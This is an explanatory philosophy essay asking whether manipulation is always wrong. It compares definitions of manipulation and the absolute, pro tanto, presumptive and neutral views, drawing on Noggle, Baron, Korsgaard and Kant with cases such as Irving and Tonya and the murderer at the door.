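# Is Manipulation Always Wrong, or Only Wrong Other Things Being Equal?

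## What manipulation is and what the dispute is about

Manipulation, in the everyday sense, means getting someone to believe, feel or do something without forcing them and without simply giving them good reasons. People do it all the time, to friends and relatives as much as to customers, yet calling someone manipulative is a criticism. Moral philosophers disagree about whether manipulators always deserve that criticism. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the first papers on the meaning of the word only to the 1970s, and few followed before the 2000s.

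The philosopher Robert Noggle gives a useful example in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has given her his reasons without success, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion. He could still charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the good points of X and the bad points of Y, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or put her in a mood in which X looks better than it is. He could convince her that her friends will scorn her for doing Y, play on a fear she has about Y, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk or end their friendship if she does Y. He could also make her feel bad about herself and present X as the remedy ("negging"), or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his ("gaslighting").

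Most people would call most of these manipulation, though the details matter. If Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about wanting it may just be fair moral criticism.

Tonya is the *target*, the person whom a manipulator tries to influence. Irving's tactics seem to lie between *rational persuasion*, which means influencing someone by offering what one takes to be good reasons, and *coercion*, which leaves the target no reasonable choice but to comply. Noggle quotes a medical example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor could convince a patient to take a drug he needs, or could make him take it. Suppose she instead lets him know that a refusal will upset her, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. Faden, Beauchamp and King called such in-between cases manipulation.

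Philosophers who write about free will also use "manipulation" for something much more drastic, reprogramming a person's whole mind by brainwashing or neurological engineering. Irving does nothing like that to Tonya. She still makes up her own mind, which is part of why ordinary cases are hard to judge.

Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that people easily confuse. The *identification question* is which influences are manipulative. The *evaluation question* is when manipulation is wrong, why, and how seriously. People can agree on either question and disagree on the other. For example, two people can agree that Irving's sulking is manipulation but disagree about whether he may do it. The dispute over whether manipulation is always wrong belongs to the evaluation question, where answers range from a flat prohibition to the view that being manipulative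 does not in itself count against an act. But making progress on this dispute requires some idea of what counts as manipulation.

### The rival definitions

According to Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Subliminal advertising is the ideal example. If a message flashed too fast to notice could make people buy a drink, which it almost certainly can't, it would do so without engaging their reasoning, and most people would call that manipulation.

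The word "bypass" is hard to interpret. On a strict reading, none of Irving's tactics counts as manipulation, since Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. On a loose reading, which covers any influence that does not work through reasoning, far too much counts as manipulation. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Both are meant to influence someone without argument, but normally neither is manipulative.

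Adding "or subverts" does not fix the definition, because people can be manipulated through sound reasoning. In a case that Cohen discusses, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, collects the most powerful arguments against theism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James manipulates Jacques without ever interfering with his reason.

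A popular variant, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended, makes concealment the mark of manipulation: the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. That fits Iago, since Othello would not have listened had he known what Iago was doing, but it doesn't fit guilt trips. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York and her father, who thinks the city too dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels terrible and cancels, although her father hid nothing from her. Klenk also notes that the concealment view oddly makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman has not manipulated him. A defender could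 require only *attempted* concealment, which removes this oddity but still excludes what Janice's father did.

Other definitions start from trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, described the manipulator as operating belief, desire and emotion as psychological "levers" in the target. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to make the target fall short of these ideals. This explains how Iago can manipulate Othello with insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief, without an outright lie.

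Pressure is harder for this account to explain. A teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. Noggle tried to bring some pressure under his definition with a story about Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks. She already knows what he would like to eat, so he is not changing her beliefs. He wants her to give his preference more weight than it deserves, which is a kind of distortion. This works for the sulk, but less well where the pressure gives the target a real reason to yield, an objection that Jongepier and Klenk (2022) press against definitions of this type in *Online manipulation*. If your partner is going to make the whole week miserable unless you give in, giving in may be quite sensible, and then it is hard to see which ideal you have fallen short of. Noggle proposed more recently, in 2025, that people who yield to manipulative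 pressure act against their own better judgement, which makes yielding a mistake too. Some of them surely do, but a person who has weighed up the miserable week and decided that the matter isn't worth it doesn't seem to be one of them.

One could instead define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. The nagging teenager and the doctor who will be upset then become the central cases, but the definition leaves out Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello when he plants a handkerchief. Most writers who stress pressure therefore treat it as one form of manipulation among others. In Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, one of the earliest, the manipulator deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. That covers nearly everything on Irving's list, but it doesn't explain why we have a single word for two such different things.

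Klenk's own answer is that manipulators have a kind of carelessness in common. On the definition in Klenk, a person manipulates when two conditions hold:

- he aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may care whether his target has reasons, but he is indifferent to whether his method shows them to her, and would have used it even if it showed her none. Klenk applies this test to a meditation app's reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they bring to mind a user's reasons to meditate, but the same reminders are manipulative if the designers wanted more use of the app and would have sent anything that produced it.

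By this test, a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulation, and so is much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he thinks the word carries no condemnation. He also allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. A year later, however, Jongepier and Klenk say the account has the advantage of distinguishing the two, since someone who makes a threat cares very much that the victim grasps the reason to comply. Klenk's verdict that Janice's father is manipulative is less secure than it looks, because Klenk does not work the case through and the father apparently thinks his worry really is something Janice ought to take into account.

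Some philosophers have therefore stopped looking for a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has what she called combinatorial vagueness. Deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and playing on non-rational impulses all bear on whether the word applies, but none is sufficient by itself or strictly necessary. Cohen develops a similar view, on which acts count as manipulation to the degree that they resemble the clearest examples. This suits Irving's list, where gaslighting and nagging have so little in common. It is less helpful when a surgeon tells a hesitant patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate and leaves out the 10% who die, because people who want to know whether that is manipulation learn only that it somewhat is.

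Jongepier and Klenk observe that if manipulative acts share no necessary feature, then no single moral reason can count against them all. For example, sulking to get one's way and comforting a friend may both be manipulative, but only the sulking looks bad. Every manipulative act could still be wrong to some degree, each for its own reason, but that claim becomes much harder to support.

### Definitions with the verdict built in

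A *moralised definition* makes wrongness part of what "manipulation" means. In 2014 the philosopher Allen Wood gave the example of "murder", understood as wrongful homicide. If manipulation means wrongful influence other than coercion, then it is always wrong by definition, and we can know this without examining any cases.

Wood opposed such definitions, in a passage that Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wood thought a moral argument should point to objective facts about a situation that give people reasons to condemn or approve of it. A word like "manipulation" is more useful when it picks out such facts than when it merely reports the condemnation. Jongepier and Klenk make the same point about social media. If someone asks what is wrong with a platform, answering that it is manipulative explains much less if "manipulative" already means "wrongful", because the answer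 partly repeats that something is wrong. They also repeat Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security drag the man out. An audience might applaud him for it, which would be strange if the word were a condemnation by definition.

Ordinary usage points the other way. Gorin remarks that people typically understand the concept in a highly moralised way, because they regard manipulativeness as a bad character trait. A definition that ignored this would be incomplete. A middle course is to define manipulation by features that people have independent grounds to dislike, such as deception, which would then explain why the word sounds like a reproach. Most philosophers who share Wood's objection to "wrongful influence" do not object to this approach.

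A non-moralised definition does not favour leniency either. In 1996 Noggle defined manipulative action by reference to ideals for belief, desire and emotion, with no mention of wrongness, and then argued that all forms of it are blameworthy. A moralised definition would have given him that conclusion without argument.

### How the width of a definition can decide the dispute

Even a definition of manipulation with no moral terms in it can settle in advance whether manipulation is always wrong, if it is wide or narrow enough. Suppose manipulation is every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and suppose it is absolutely wrong, meaning wrong whatever the stakes. Then it is wrong to smile at a clerk, since a smile is neither an argument nor a threat. Almost nobody will accept that, so this definition makes the claim that manipulation is always wrong absurd.

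A narrow definition has the opposite effect. If manipulation means only deceiving people to harm them, then "manipulation is always wrong" is close to a truism, and the definition excludes the guilt trips and sulks that made the question interesting. Someone who uses the narrow definition and says manipulation is always wrong may agree about each particular case with someone who uses the wide one and says it is often fine.

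Moral judgements also influence definitions. Cohen opens with an ordinary morning that he describes as one manipulation after another, including choosing clothes to impress possible collaborators and giving a grouchy landlord a big smile. A few pages later, he uses an interview suit and a smile at a clerk as counterexamples to the "bypass" definition, on the grounds that they are sensible, normal behaviour that nobody would call manipulative. He allows that such things may be manipulative under some descriptions. Still, they seem to fall outside the concept largely because they are innocent, and anyone who tests definitions this way is relying on a moral verdict before the moral argument begins. Cohen's moral position, that manipulation is not even typically bad, depends in part on how many harmless acts count as manipulation.

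In this report, *manipulation* means intentionally steering a target by trickery or by pressure short of coercion, without implying that doing so is wrong. Trickery includes lying to steer someone and, more subtly, giving them misplaced emotions or a distorted sense of what matters. Pressure includes nagging, sulking and threatening to withdraw affection. It becomes coercion at roughly the point where, as Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put it in 1992, it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to hold out. An ordinary smile at a clerk is not manipulation, and neither is wearing a suit to an interview, unless the wearer is using it to pass for something he is not.

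To manipulate someone intentionally, a person must be trying to influence them, but need not think of what they are doing as manipulation. Marcia Baron, whose work Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it is enough to want the other person to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and at some level Joan means them to, though she would sincerely deny it.

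Charm fits this usage least well. If Irving flatters Tonya with compliments he doesn't believe, he is tricking her. But if he is just delightful company because he wants her to say yes, it is hard to find a trick or any pressure, and people disagree about whether he is manipulating her.

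## Absolute, pro tanto, presumptive and neutral: the possible verdicts

Describing manipulation as trickery or pressure does not settle how much it matters morally that an act is manipulative. There are five main answers, which can sound alike because most of their supporters would agree that manipulation is "usually wrong but sometimes justified".

- *Absolutely wrong*: a manipulative act is wrong all things considered, whatever the stakes.
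- *Pro tanto wrong*: the fact that an act is manipulative is always a moral reason against it. Stronger reasons can outweigh this one, and then the act is permissible, but the reason against it still counts.
- *Presumptively wrong*: a manipulative act is wrong unless special circumstances remove the wrongness. Where they do, the fact that it is manipulative is no reason against it at all.
- *The combined view*: manipulation is presumptively wrong, and wherever the presumption stands, it is pro tanto wrong.
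- *The neutral view*: the fact that an act is manipulative does not in itself count against it. When a manipulative act is wrong, something else about it makes it wrong.

Few philosophers think manipulation is absolutely wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position with Kant's notorious claim that lying is always wrong, and finds it just as unappealing. An absolute prohibition holds whatever the stakes, so a prohibition that gives way once enough lives are at stake (threshold deontology) is not absolute.

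"Pro tanto" is Latin for "to that extent". A pro tanto reason can have any weight, though the term is easy to misread as "slightly". The reason against swindling a widow out of her savings is much stronger than the reason against sulking to get one's choice of restaurant, and someone who thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong might still condemn nearly every case of it.

The neutral view also allows that particular acts of manipulation are wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, discusses an example from Sophie Gibert in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert thinks this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled, and on her account manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, such as this one. Someone with a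 neutral view could even think that most manipulation is wrong, if most of it deceives or harms people, so Cohen's claim that manipulation is "not even typically bad" goes further than neutrality requires.

The simple presumptive view is incomplete. It holds that manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all, but it leaves open whether manipulation in all other cases is forbidden whatever the stakes or can still be justified by good enough reasons. If manipulation could be justified only by removing its wrongness, nobody who rightly manipulated someone would have anything to regret, which seems false. On the combined view, manipulation can be permissible either because something removes its wrongness or because good enough reasons outweigh it, and in the second case the manipulator still has something to regret.

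### Ross, Kagan and the phrase "prima facie"

The vocabulary goes back to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that people have several basic kinds of duty, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs they have done and not harming others, and that no formula settles which comes first when they conflict. He called these "prima facie duties". Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and you break the promise to prevent a serious accident. Ross thought you would be doing the right thing, but that the promise would still count, so you should feel some compunction and make it up to your friend. In today's terms, he thought that breaking a promise is pro tanto wrong.

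Unfortunately, "prima facie" means "at first sight", which suggests that the duty might be an illusion. Ross apologised for the phrase in the same book, but it stuck. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan drew the distinction that many philosophers now follow. In Kagan's usage, a pro tanto reason has genuine weight even when other reasons outweigh it, whereas a prima facie reason appears to be a reason but may not be one.

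Neither usage quite fits the presumptive view, which holds that manipulation really is wrong, not just apparently wrong, unless something removes the wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless calls this view "prima facie". Parmer prefers "wrong by default" because it sounds less like a claim about what we know. So when a philosopher writes that manipulation is prima facie wrong, you can't tell from the phrase alone which position they hold. If they think a manipulator whose act was justified still has something to regret or make up for, they probably mean what Ross meant.

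### Outweighing and defeating

The difference between the pro tanto and presumptive views rests on two ways a reason can fail to settle what to do. Other reasons can *outweigh* it, in which case it still counts, or the circumstances can *defeat* it, in which case it doesn't count at all. Parmer calls the first case an exception and the second an exemption: "Exceptions outweigh, while exemptions undercut." If you break a promise to save many lives, you have made an exception, and the promisee's claim on you remains in force although it is weaker than the claims of the people you saved. A boxer who knocks out his opponent has an exemption. Knocking people out is normally wrong, but his opponent agreed to the match and so has no claim against being hit in it.

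Parmer uses "wrong by default" to mean that manipulation is permissible only if an exception or an exemption applies, which amounts to the combined view.

One test of whether the reason against manipulating someone was outweighed or defeated is whether the manipulator owes the target anything afterwards, such as an apology or some kind of repair. An outweighed reason leaves behind what philosophers call a *moral remainder*, the residue of a justified wrong, while a defeated reason does not. For example, you owe your friend an apology for the broken promise, but the boxer owes his opponent nothing.

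Gibert applies this test to a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. She says the negotiator owes no apology or reparations, and she takes this as a sign that the manipulation was not wrong even by default. But as Parmer points out, the police don't owe a hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, and locking people up is certainly wrong by default. The lack of a duty to apologize is some evidence against the claim that manipulation always wrongs its target, but it doesn't show whether this man's conduct defeated a presumption against manipulating him or whether there was never such a presumption. To choose between the presumptive and neutral views, we would have to ask whether manipulation is objectionable in ordinary circumstances, where nobody has forfeited or agreed to anything, even when it infringes no other right and does no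 harm.

Another test is whether it would have been better to get the same result without manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the Irving and Tonya story in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would think he did the right thing, but it also seems he should have preferred an honest way of helping her if he could find one. So the reason against manipulating her still counted. By contrast, nobody thinks a footballer who feints left and runs right should have looked for a way past the defender without misleading him.

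This test must hold everything else fixed, which is difficult with real examples. If Irving's trick would make Tonya less able to trust her friends, then an honest method is better for a reason that someone with a neutral view can accept. The comparison supports the pro tanto view only if the honest method is still better when both methods have the same chance of success, side effects and burdens, and when the manipulation involves no lie or broken promise that would be wrong anyway. Once these other factors are removed, it can be hard to say whether any preference for honesty is left, and people who are already sure that manipulation is bad will find it easier to see one.

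The two tests also measure slightly different things. The apology test shows whether the act wronged someone, since an apology is owed to a person. The better-route test shows whether there is any reason at all against the act. If you throw a broken toaster in the bin because there is nowhere to recycle it, recycling would have been better, but you don't owe anybody an apology. Some defenders of the pro tanto view make the stronger claim that manipulation always wrongs its target. *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis that builds on Noggle's trickery definition, argues that manipulation fails to respect the target as a rational agent, so the manipulator wrongs the target even when he ought to go ahead. You could reject this and still believe that manipulation is always a reason against an act, which is all that "pro tanto wrong" strictly requires.

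### Baron's version of the combined view

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the combined view to Marcia Baron's 2014 paper *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation*. Her examples include cases of both defeat and outweighing, although she doesn't always make clear which is which.

In one example, an estate agent scents a house with vanilla before a viewing so that buyers will feel relaxed and welcome. Baron finds this "not morally objectionable at all", which suggests that any presumption against it is defeated. The example isn't ideal, because it's doubtful that the scent is manipulation. *Manipulation and Influence* denies that it is, provided the agent is sincere, since the scent may simply help buyers imagine the place as a home, as tidying it would. Stage drama and misdirection in games, which the Stanford Encyclopedia uses to illustrate defeat, are better examples because the playwright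 intends to stir the audience's emotions and the player intends to give the opponent false beliefs.

Baron's other main example is a boss so arrogant that he rejects any idea he doesn't believe is his own. His staff drop hints until he "comes up with" the idea they wanted. To explain why this may be acceptable, Baron borrows P. F. Strawson's distinction between the attitudes we take towards people we have relationships with and the "objective attitude", in which we see someone as a thing to manage, cure or train. We usually take the objective attitude towards people whose agency is impaired. Baron thinks the boss has made himself a suitable subject for a small dose of it.

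Baron says that manipulating someone who is deaf to reason is in some instances "not wrong". But she also says that it "generally leaves a moral residue" and is something to avoid. She asks whether the goal is important enough, and the chance of convincing the person slight enough, to warrant it. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the view that the presumption against manipulation is defeated in such cases. If there were no reason against tricking a boss who won't listen, there would be nothing to leave a residue, and his staff could trick him over trivial matters too.

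*Manipulation and Influence* similarly objects that either the importance of the goal justifies the manipulation, in which case the boss may still be wronged, or the boss's conduct means that manipulating him isn't a wrong at all, in which case the goal need not be important. It concludes that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. But the objection applies only to the boss, and it fails if Baron's "not wrong" means "not wrong on balance". On that reading, the boss is a case of outweighing, the scented house is a case of defeat, and Baron does hold the combined view. The residue could also be something weaker than a wrong, such as the staff's wish for a more reasonable boss, since people can regret having to do something without having wronged anyone by doing it.

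### One case, five verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia has another version of the story in which Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who needs to find it. Suppose he has time for only one of two methods. He could honestly offer her a lighter sentence in return for the location, or manipulate her by making her believe her comrades have been laughing at her. Suppose also that the bomb will kill 100 people if he fails, and that the methods don't differ in any other morally important way.

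If both methods work 90% of the time, Irving should expect 10 deaths whichever he picks. The lives at stake give him a very strong reason to question Tonya, but no reason to manipulate her, because honesty is just as likely to save them. On the pro tanto view, he then has a reason not to manipulate her that nothing outweighs, so he must make the honest offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia says only that avoiding manipulation would be "morally better", but if manipulation is wrong whenever nothing outweighs its wrongness, it is wrong here.

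If Tonya's crime defeats the presumption against manipulating her, Irving can choose either method. The same is true on the neutral view.

Now suppose the honest offer works only 60% of the time, while manipulation still works 90% of the time. Honesty then means 40 expected deaths instead of 10, and an absolutist has to accept the extra 30. On every other view, Irving may manipulate Tonya, or at least he may if the presumption against it is defeated or outweighed.

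| View | Both methods work 90% of the time | Honesty 60%, manipulation 90% | What is left over if he manipulates her in the 60% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely wrong | Must be honest | Must be honest | He has acted wrongly |
| Pro tanto wrong | Must be honest | May manipulate | Regret, and a reason to look for better honest methods |
| Presumptively wrong, with the presumption defeated | May do either | May manipulate | Nothing |
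| Combined view | Must be honest, unless the presumption is defeated | May manipulate | The same as on the pro tanto view, or nothing if the presumption is defeated |
| Neutral | May do either | May manipulate | Nothing, as far as manipulation goes |

The table leaves out the simple presumptive view when the presumption has not been defeated. Manipulation is then wrong in both situations, because on this view it is permissible only if its wrongness is removed.

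It matters what defeats the presumption. If the 100 lives defeated it, Irving would have no reason to prefer honesty even when honesty would save them just as well as manipulation, since the same lives are at stake either way. Most people who think the lives justify manipulation presumably mean that the lives outweigh the wrong when manipulation is needed to save them. Tonya's own conduct is a better candidate for defeating the presumption, since it is the same whichever method Irving chooses and it bears on what she can complain about.

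The views disagree about less than the table might suggest. If the honest method works 89% of the time, choosing it means one more expected death, and most people who hold the pro tanto view would say that one life outweighs the wrong of playing on a bomber's pride. So in this case the pro tanto view and a defeated presumption lead to different actions only if the methods are almost exactly equally effective. The disagreement matters more in practice when the stakes are low. If bluffing would save you £20 on a used car, it matters a lot whether you need a reason good enough to outweigh a wrong, or whether the conventions of haggling mean that there's no wrong to outweigh.

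The distinction also affects what the FBI, Irving's employer, should do next. If the reason against manipulation was merely outweighed, the FBI has a moral reason to develop honest methods that work more than 60% of the time, so that the next interrogator doesn't face the same choice. If that reason was defeated, the FBI's only reason to develop such methods is that any more effective method would be useful.

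### Could manipulation count in favour of an act?

All five views assume that if being manipulative makes any moral difference in itself, it counts against an act. Jonathan Dancy challenges this kind of assumption in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he defends *holism* about reasons, the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If you have borrowed a book from me, that is normally a reason to give it back to me, but not if you discover that I stole it from the library. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it's red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that it's blue.

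For manipulation, the book example corresponds to defeat, which the presumptive and combined views already allow. Dancy accepts that some features may be reasons by default, counting in a certain direction unless something switches them off. The drug example goes further, because the reason comes to count in the opposite direction. A magician's misdirection might be a case like this, since the trickery she uses to steer the audience's attention seems to be part of what makes the show good. Someone who took this seriously could even think that Irving should prefer to manipulate Tonya when both methods work 90% of the time, perhaps because it is fitting for a person who planned to deceive a whole city to be deceived herself. I doubt many people would agree, but none of the five views allows it.

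Dancy also points out that circumstances can weaken a reason without removing it. Tonya's crime might weaken her complaint about being manipulated, leaving Irving only a very small reason to prefer the honest method. This would explain why people hesitate over whether he owes her anything, and it makes outweighing and defeating harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest.

A defender of the pro tanto view could reply to the magician example that the audience's delight counts in favour of the show, and the misdirection is only how the magician produces it. The misdirection might still count very slightly against the act, though the delight easily outweighs it. But the magician would then have a moral reason, however small, to prefer an equally delightful show without misdirection, and it's difficult to believe that she does.

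## Is manipulation forbidden whatever the stakes?

Hardly any philosopher thinks so, and Noggle names no defender of the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But there is a simple argument for it, which draws on Kant, and many people who reject the conclusion find the premises attractive:

1. Whoever manipulates a person uses that person's agency as a tool, and so treats them merely as a means.
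2. Nobody may ever treat a person merely as a means, whatever the stakes.
3. So nobody may ever manipulate a person.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

### Do manipulators always treat people merely as means?

The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, and there's nothing wrong with that. In *The Right to Lie*, the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard (1986) distinguishes using someone from merely using them by asking whether the other person *could* agree to what you are doing. To agree, they must know what is going on and have some power over it, so an action that works only because they are ignorant or powerless fails the test.

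Suppose you borrow money from Korsgaard and falsely promise to repay it next week. She knows you're lying but wants you to have the money anyway. She can hand it over, but she can't accept your promise. She is either giving you a handout or pretending to be fooled. So nobody can agree to a false promise, not even someone who doesn't mind losing the money. Korsgaard compares the person who makes one to someone working a machine, looking for the levers that will get the result they want.

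This fits trickery very well, since Iago's plan fails if Othello understands it.

This test works badly for pressure. When Hansel sulks about the restaurant, Gretel knows exactly what he's doing and can refuse. She may decide it isn't worth the argument and give in, as Hansel intended. So he passes the test, and so do the nagging teenager and Janice's father. If manipulation includes pressure, some manipulators don't treat people merely as means in this sense.

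Korsgaard also gives a wider account of using people, which would include Hansel. On this account, any attempt to control someone's actions or reactions, except by appealing to their reason, treats them as a mere means. She accepts that this covers a lot of everyday behaviour, such as tidying up an anecdote to be sure of the reaction you want. The first premise is then true of all manipulation, but the argument also forbids improving a funny story, whatever the stakes. Korsgaard also notes a difficulty that interested Plato. You have to present an argument in some way, and if your listener admires you, it's hard to do that without taking some advantage of their admiration.

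Alternatively, treating someone merely as a means could be having no regard for their interests. That would make the second premise easier to accept, but then Irving doesn't treat Tonya merely as a means when he manipulates her into staying away from an abusive partner, since he does it for her sake. Korsgaard would reject this reading, because what matters to her is whether Tonya gets a chance to choose, not whether Tonya would have approved. But no reading of "merely as a means" seems to cover all manipulation without also covering things that almost everyone considers innocent.

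### May anyone ever treat people merely as means?

The best evidence for a prohibition on using people comes from cases like this one, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*. A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which nearly everyone thinks would be monstrous. Yet most people think it is fine to divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. One person dies instead of five in both cases, but the surgeon needs the patient's body to save the five, whereas diverting the trolley would save the workers even if nobody were on the other track.

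This is a good reason to think that using people is especially objectionable. But the surgeon saves only five lives, so it doesn't show that using people is wrong whatever the stakes. It also doesn't show that milder ways of using someone, such as playing on his vanity, would be wrong if five lives depended on it.

An absolutist could appeal to a claim about responsibility that Korsgaard finds in Kant. On this view, if you put the facts honestly to someone and he chooses badly, he is responsible for the result, but if you manipulate him, you take control of the outcome and become responsible for it. This is partly right, because people shouldn't have to treat everyone else's choices as theirs to manage.

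But suppose a drunk friend is looking for his car keys. You have told him all the reasons not to drive and he isn't listening. You know he can't bear to upset people, so you could exaggerate how hurt you'll be if he leaves now. If nothing else would work, an absolutist has to say that you must let him drive. If he then kills a cyclist, it's hard to believe that you did everything you should have done.

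Taking the keys by force may be no better than manipulating your friend, since Korsgaard describes coercion and deception as parallel wrongs. Physical coercion treats someone's body as a tool, and lying treats their reason as one. If you may take your friend's keys, and the police may arrest him if he drives off, then the second premise is false as it stands. The absolutist about manipulation would have to explain why tricks are worse than force. Kant thought that lying was worse because it violates autonomy more directly, and Korsgaard thinks it would be "cleaner" to kick a murderer off your porch than to lie to him. But in Allen Wood's example, the audience applauds a politician who manipulates a heckler instead of having him dragged out, so people don't consistently think that force is better.

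### The murderer at the door

Kant considered a similar case in an essay of 1797. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend, his intended victim, is at home. Kant held that you must not lie. He added that if you say your friend is out, and he has in fact slipped out without your knowing, you could justly be blamed for his death if the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him.

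Korsgaard argues that Kant's principles conflict over whether you may lie to the murderer. One principle, the Formula of Universal Law, forbids acting on a plan that you could not will everyone to follow. On her interpretation, a plan fails if it would stop working once everyone in your circumstances adopted it. False promises fail, because if everyone raised money by making them, nobody would believe them. But the lie to the murderer passes. He presumably hasn't announced what he intends to do, so he thinks you take him for an ordinary visitor and wouldn't expect you to lie to him, even if everyone always lied to murderers. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids this lie too.

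Another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, requires us always to treat people as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard agrees that it forbids every lie, including this one. Her solution is to treat it as an ideal to live up to in ordinary life, but as a goal to work towards when living up to it would make you "a tool of evil". The Formula of Universal Law still sets a limit that nobody may cross, however bad the circumstances.

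On this theory you may lie to the murderer, and Korsgaard thinks a person with a good character would. The permission depends on the murderer's methods, not on how many lives are at stake. He is trying to use your honesty as a tool, and you may resist lies with lies as you may resist force with force. Still, you can reasonably regret having had to lie, since you fell short of an ideal you care about. She contrasts this with breaking a promise in circumstances that everyone understands to cancel it, where regret would be "obsessive". This is close to Parmer's distinction between exceptions and exemptions.

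Her theory extends easily from lies to other kinds of trickery. You could frighten the murderer away by truthfully mentioning that the man across the road is a police officer, hoping the murderer will imagine that the officer is watching him. The murderer thinks you suspect nothing, so the trick would work even if everyone used it.

The theory is harder to extend to emotional pressure. A false promise works only because most promises are honest, but nagging and sulking would often still work if everyone used them, though life would be miserable. So when we depart from the ideal, the principle meant to set the final limit rules out almost no emotional pressure. We would have to rely on Korsgaard's advice that the ideal can still help us choose the least objectionable method.

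It is also doubtful whether Korsgaard's permission covers the right people. She discusses a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey to find suitable people to give money to. If you have guessed what he's up to, her argument doesn't forbid you to lie to him and collect the money, although she thinks it would be better to tell him you know. But your drunk friend hasn't deceived or threatened anybody, so you have no lies or force to resist. Korsgaard does say that we may need special principles when nature, rather than other people, prevents us from living up to the ideal, such as in serious illness. Drunkenness might count too. But she works out her principles only for dealing with evil, and most people who manipulate someone for that person's own good aren't dealing with evil.

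### Prohibitions that give way at a threshold

Deontology, in the sense used here, is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results overall. *Threshold deontologists* accept this up to a point. On their view, manipulation would be wrong until the harm it could avert passes a certain level, T.

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the version that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. You may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death or torture, but you may, and perhaps must, if it would save enough people. According to Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Moore compares the prohibition to a dam, where the water can rise a long way before it spills over.

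In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis objects that there seems to be no reason to set T at one level rather than another. Suppose terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. In Act 1 you murder one person to save one hostage, in Act 2 you murder one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. Someone who thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right seems to be committed to a point at which the act becomes right. But it's hard to see what could make Act 27 right if Act 26 is wrong, and the difference between right and wrong isn't supposed to be arbitrary.

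Ellis thinks that appealing to a wise person's judgement of each case only names the problem, because judgement needs a basis. He gives the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. We can judge whether the driver was justified, because the limit and his excuse both concern protecting life and limb. But a deontologist thinks murder is wrong for reasons unrelated to its results, so there is no common scale on which to compare it with the lives it would save.

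There may be such a scale for manipulation. If manipulating people is wrong because it interferes with their running their own lives, then death interferes much more. Manipulating your drunk friend takes one decision away from him, but it may save all his later ones. Korsgaard, who borrows the idea from John Rawls's theory of justice, suggests something similar for equal liberty. We may depart from it when insisting on it would undermine liberty itself, but not merely because insisting on it would have very bad consequences. This approach covers only harms to people's agency, so it doesn't explain whether you may manipulate someone to prevent pain or financial ruin. And if the aim is to protect as much agency as possible, it's unclear why T should be any higher than the harm the manipulation does.

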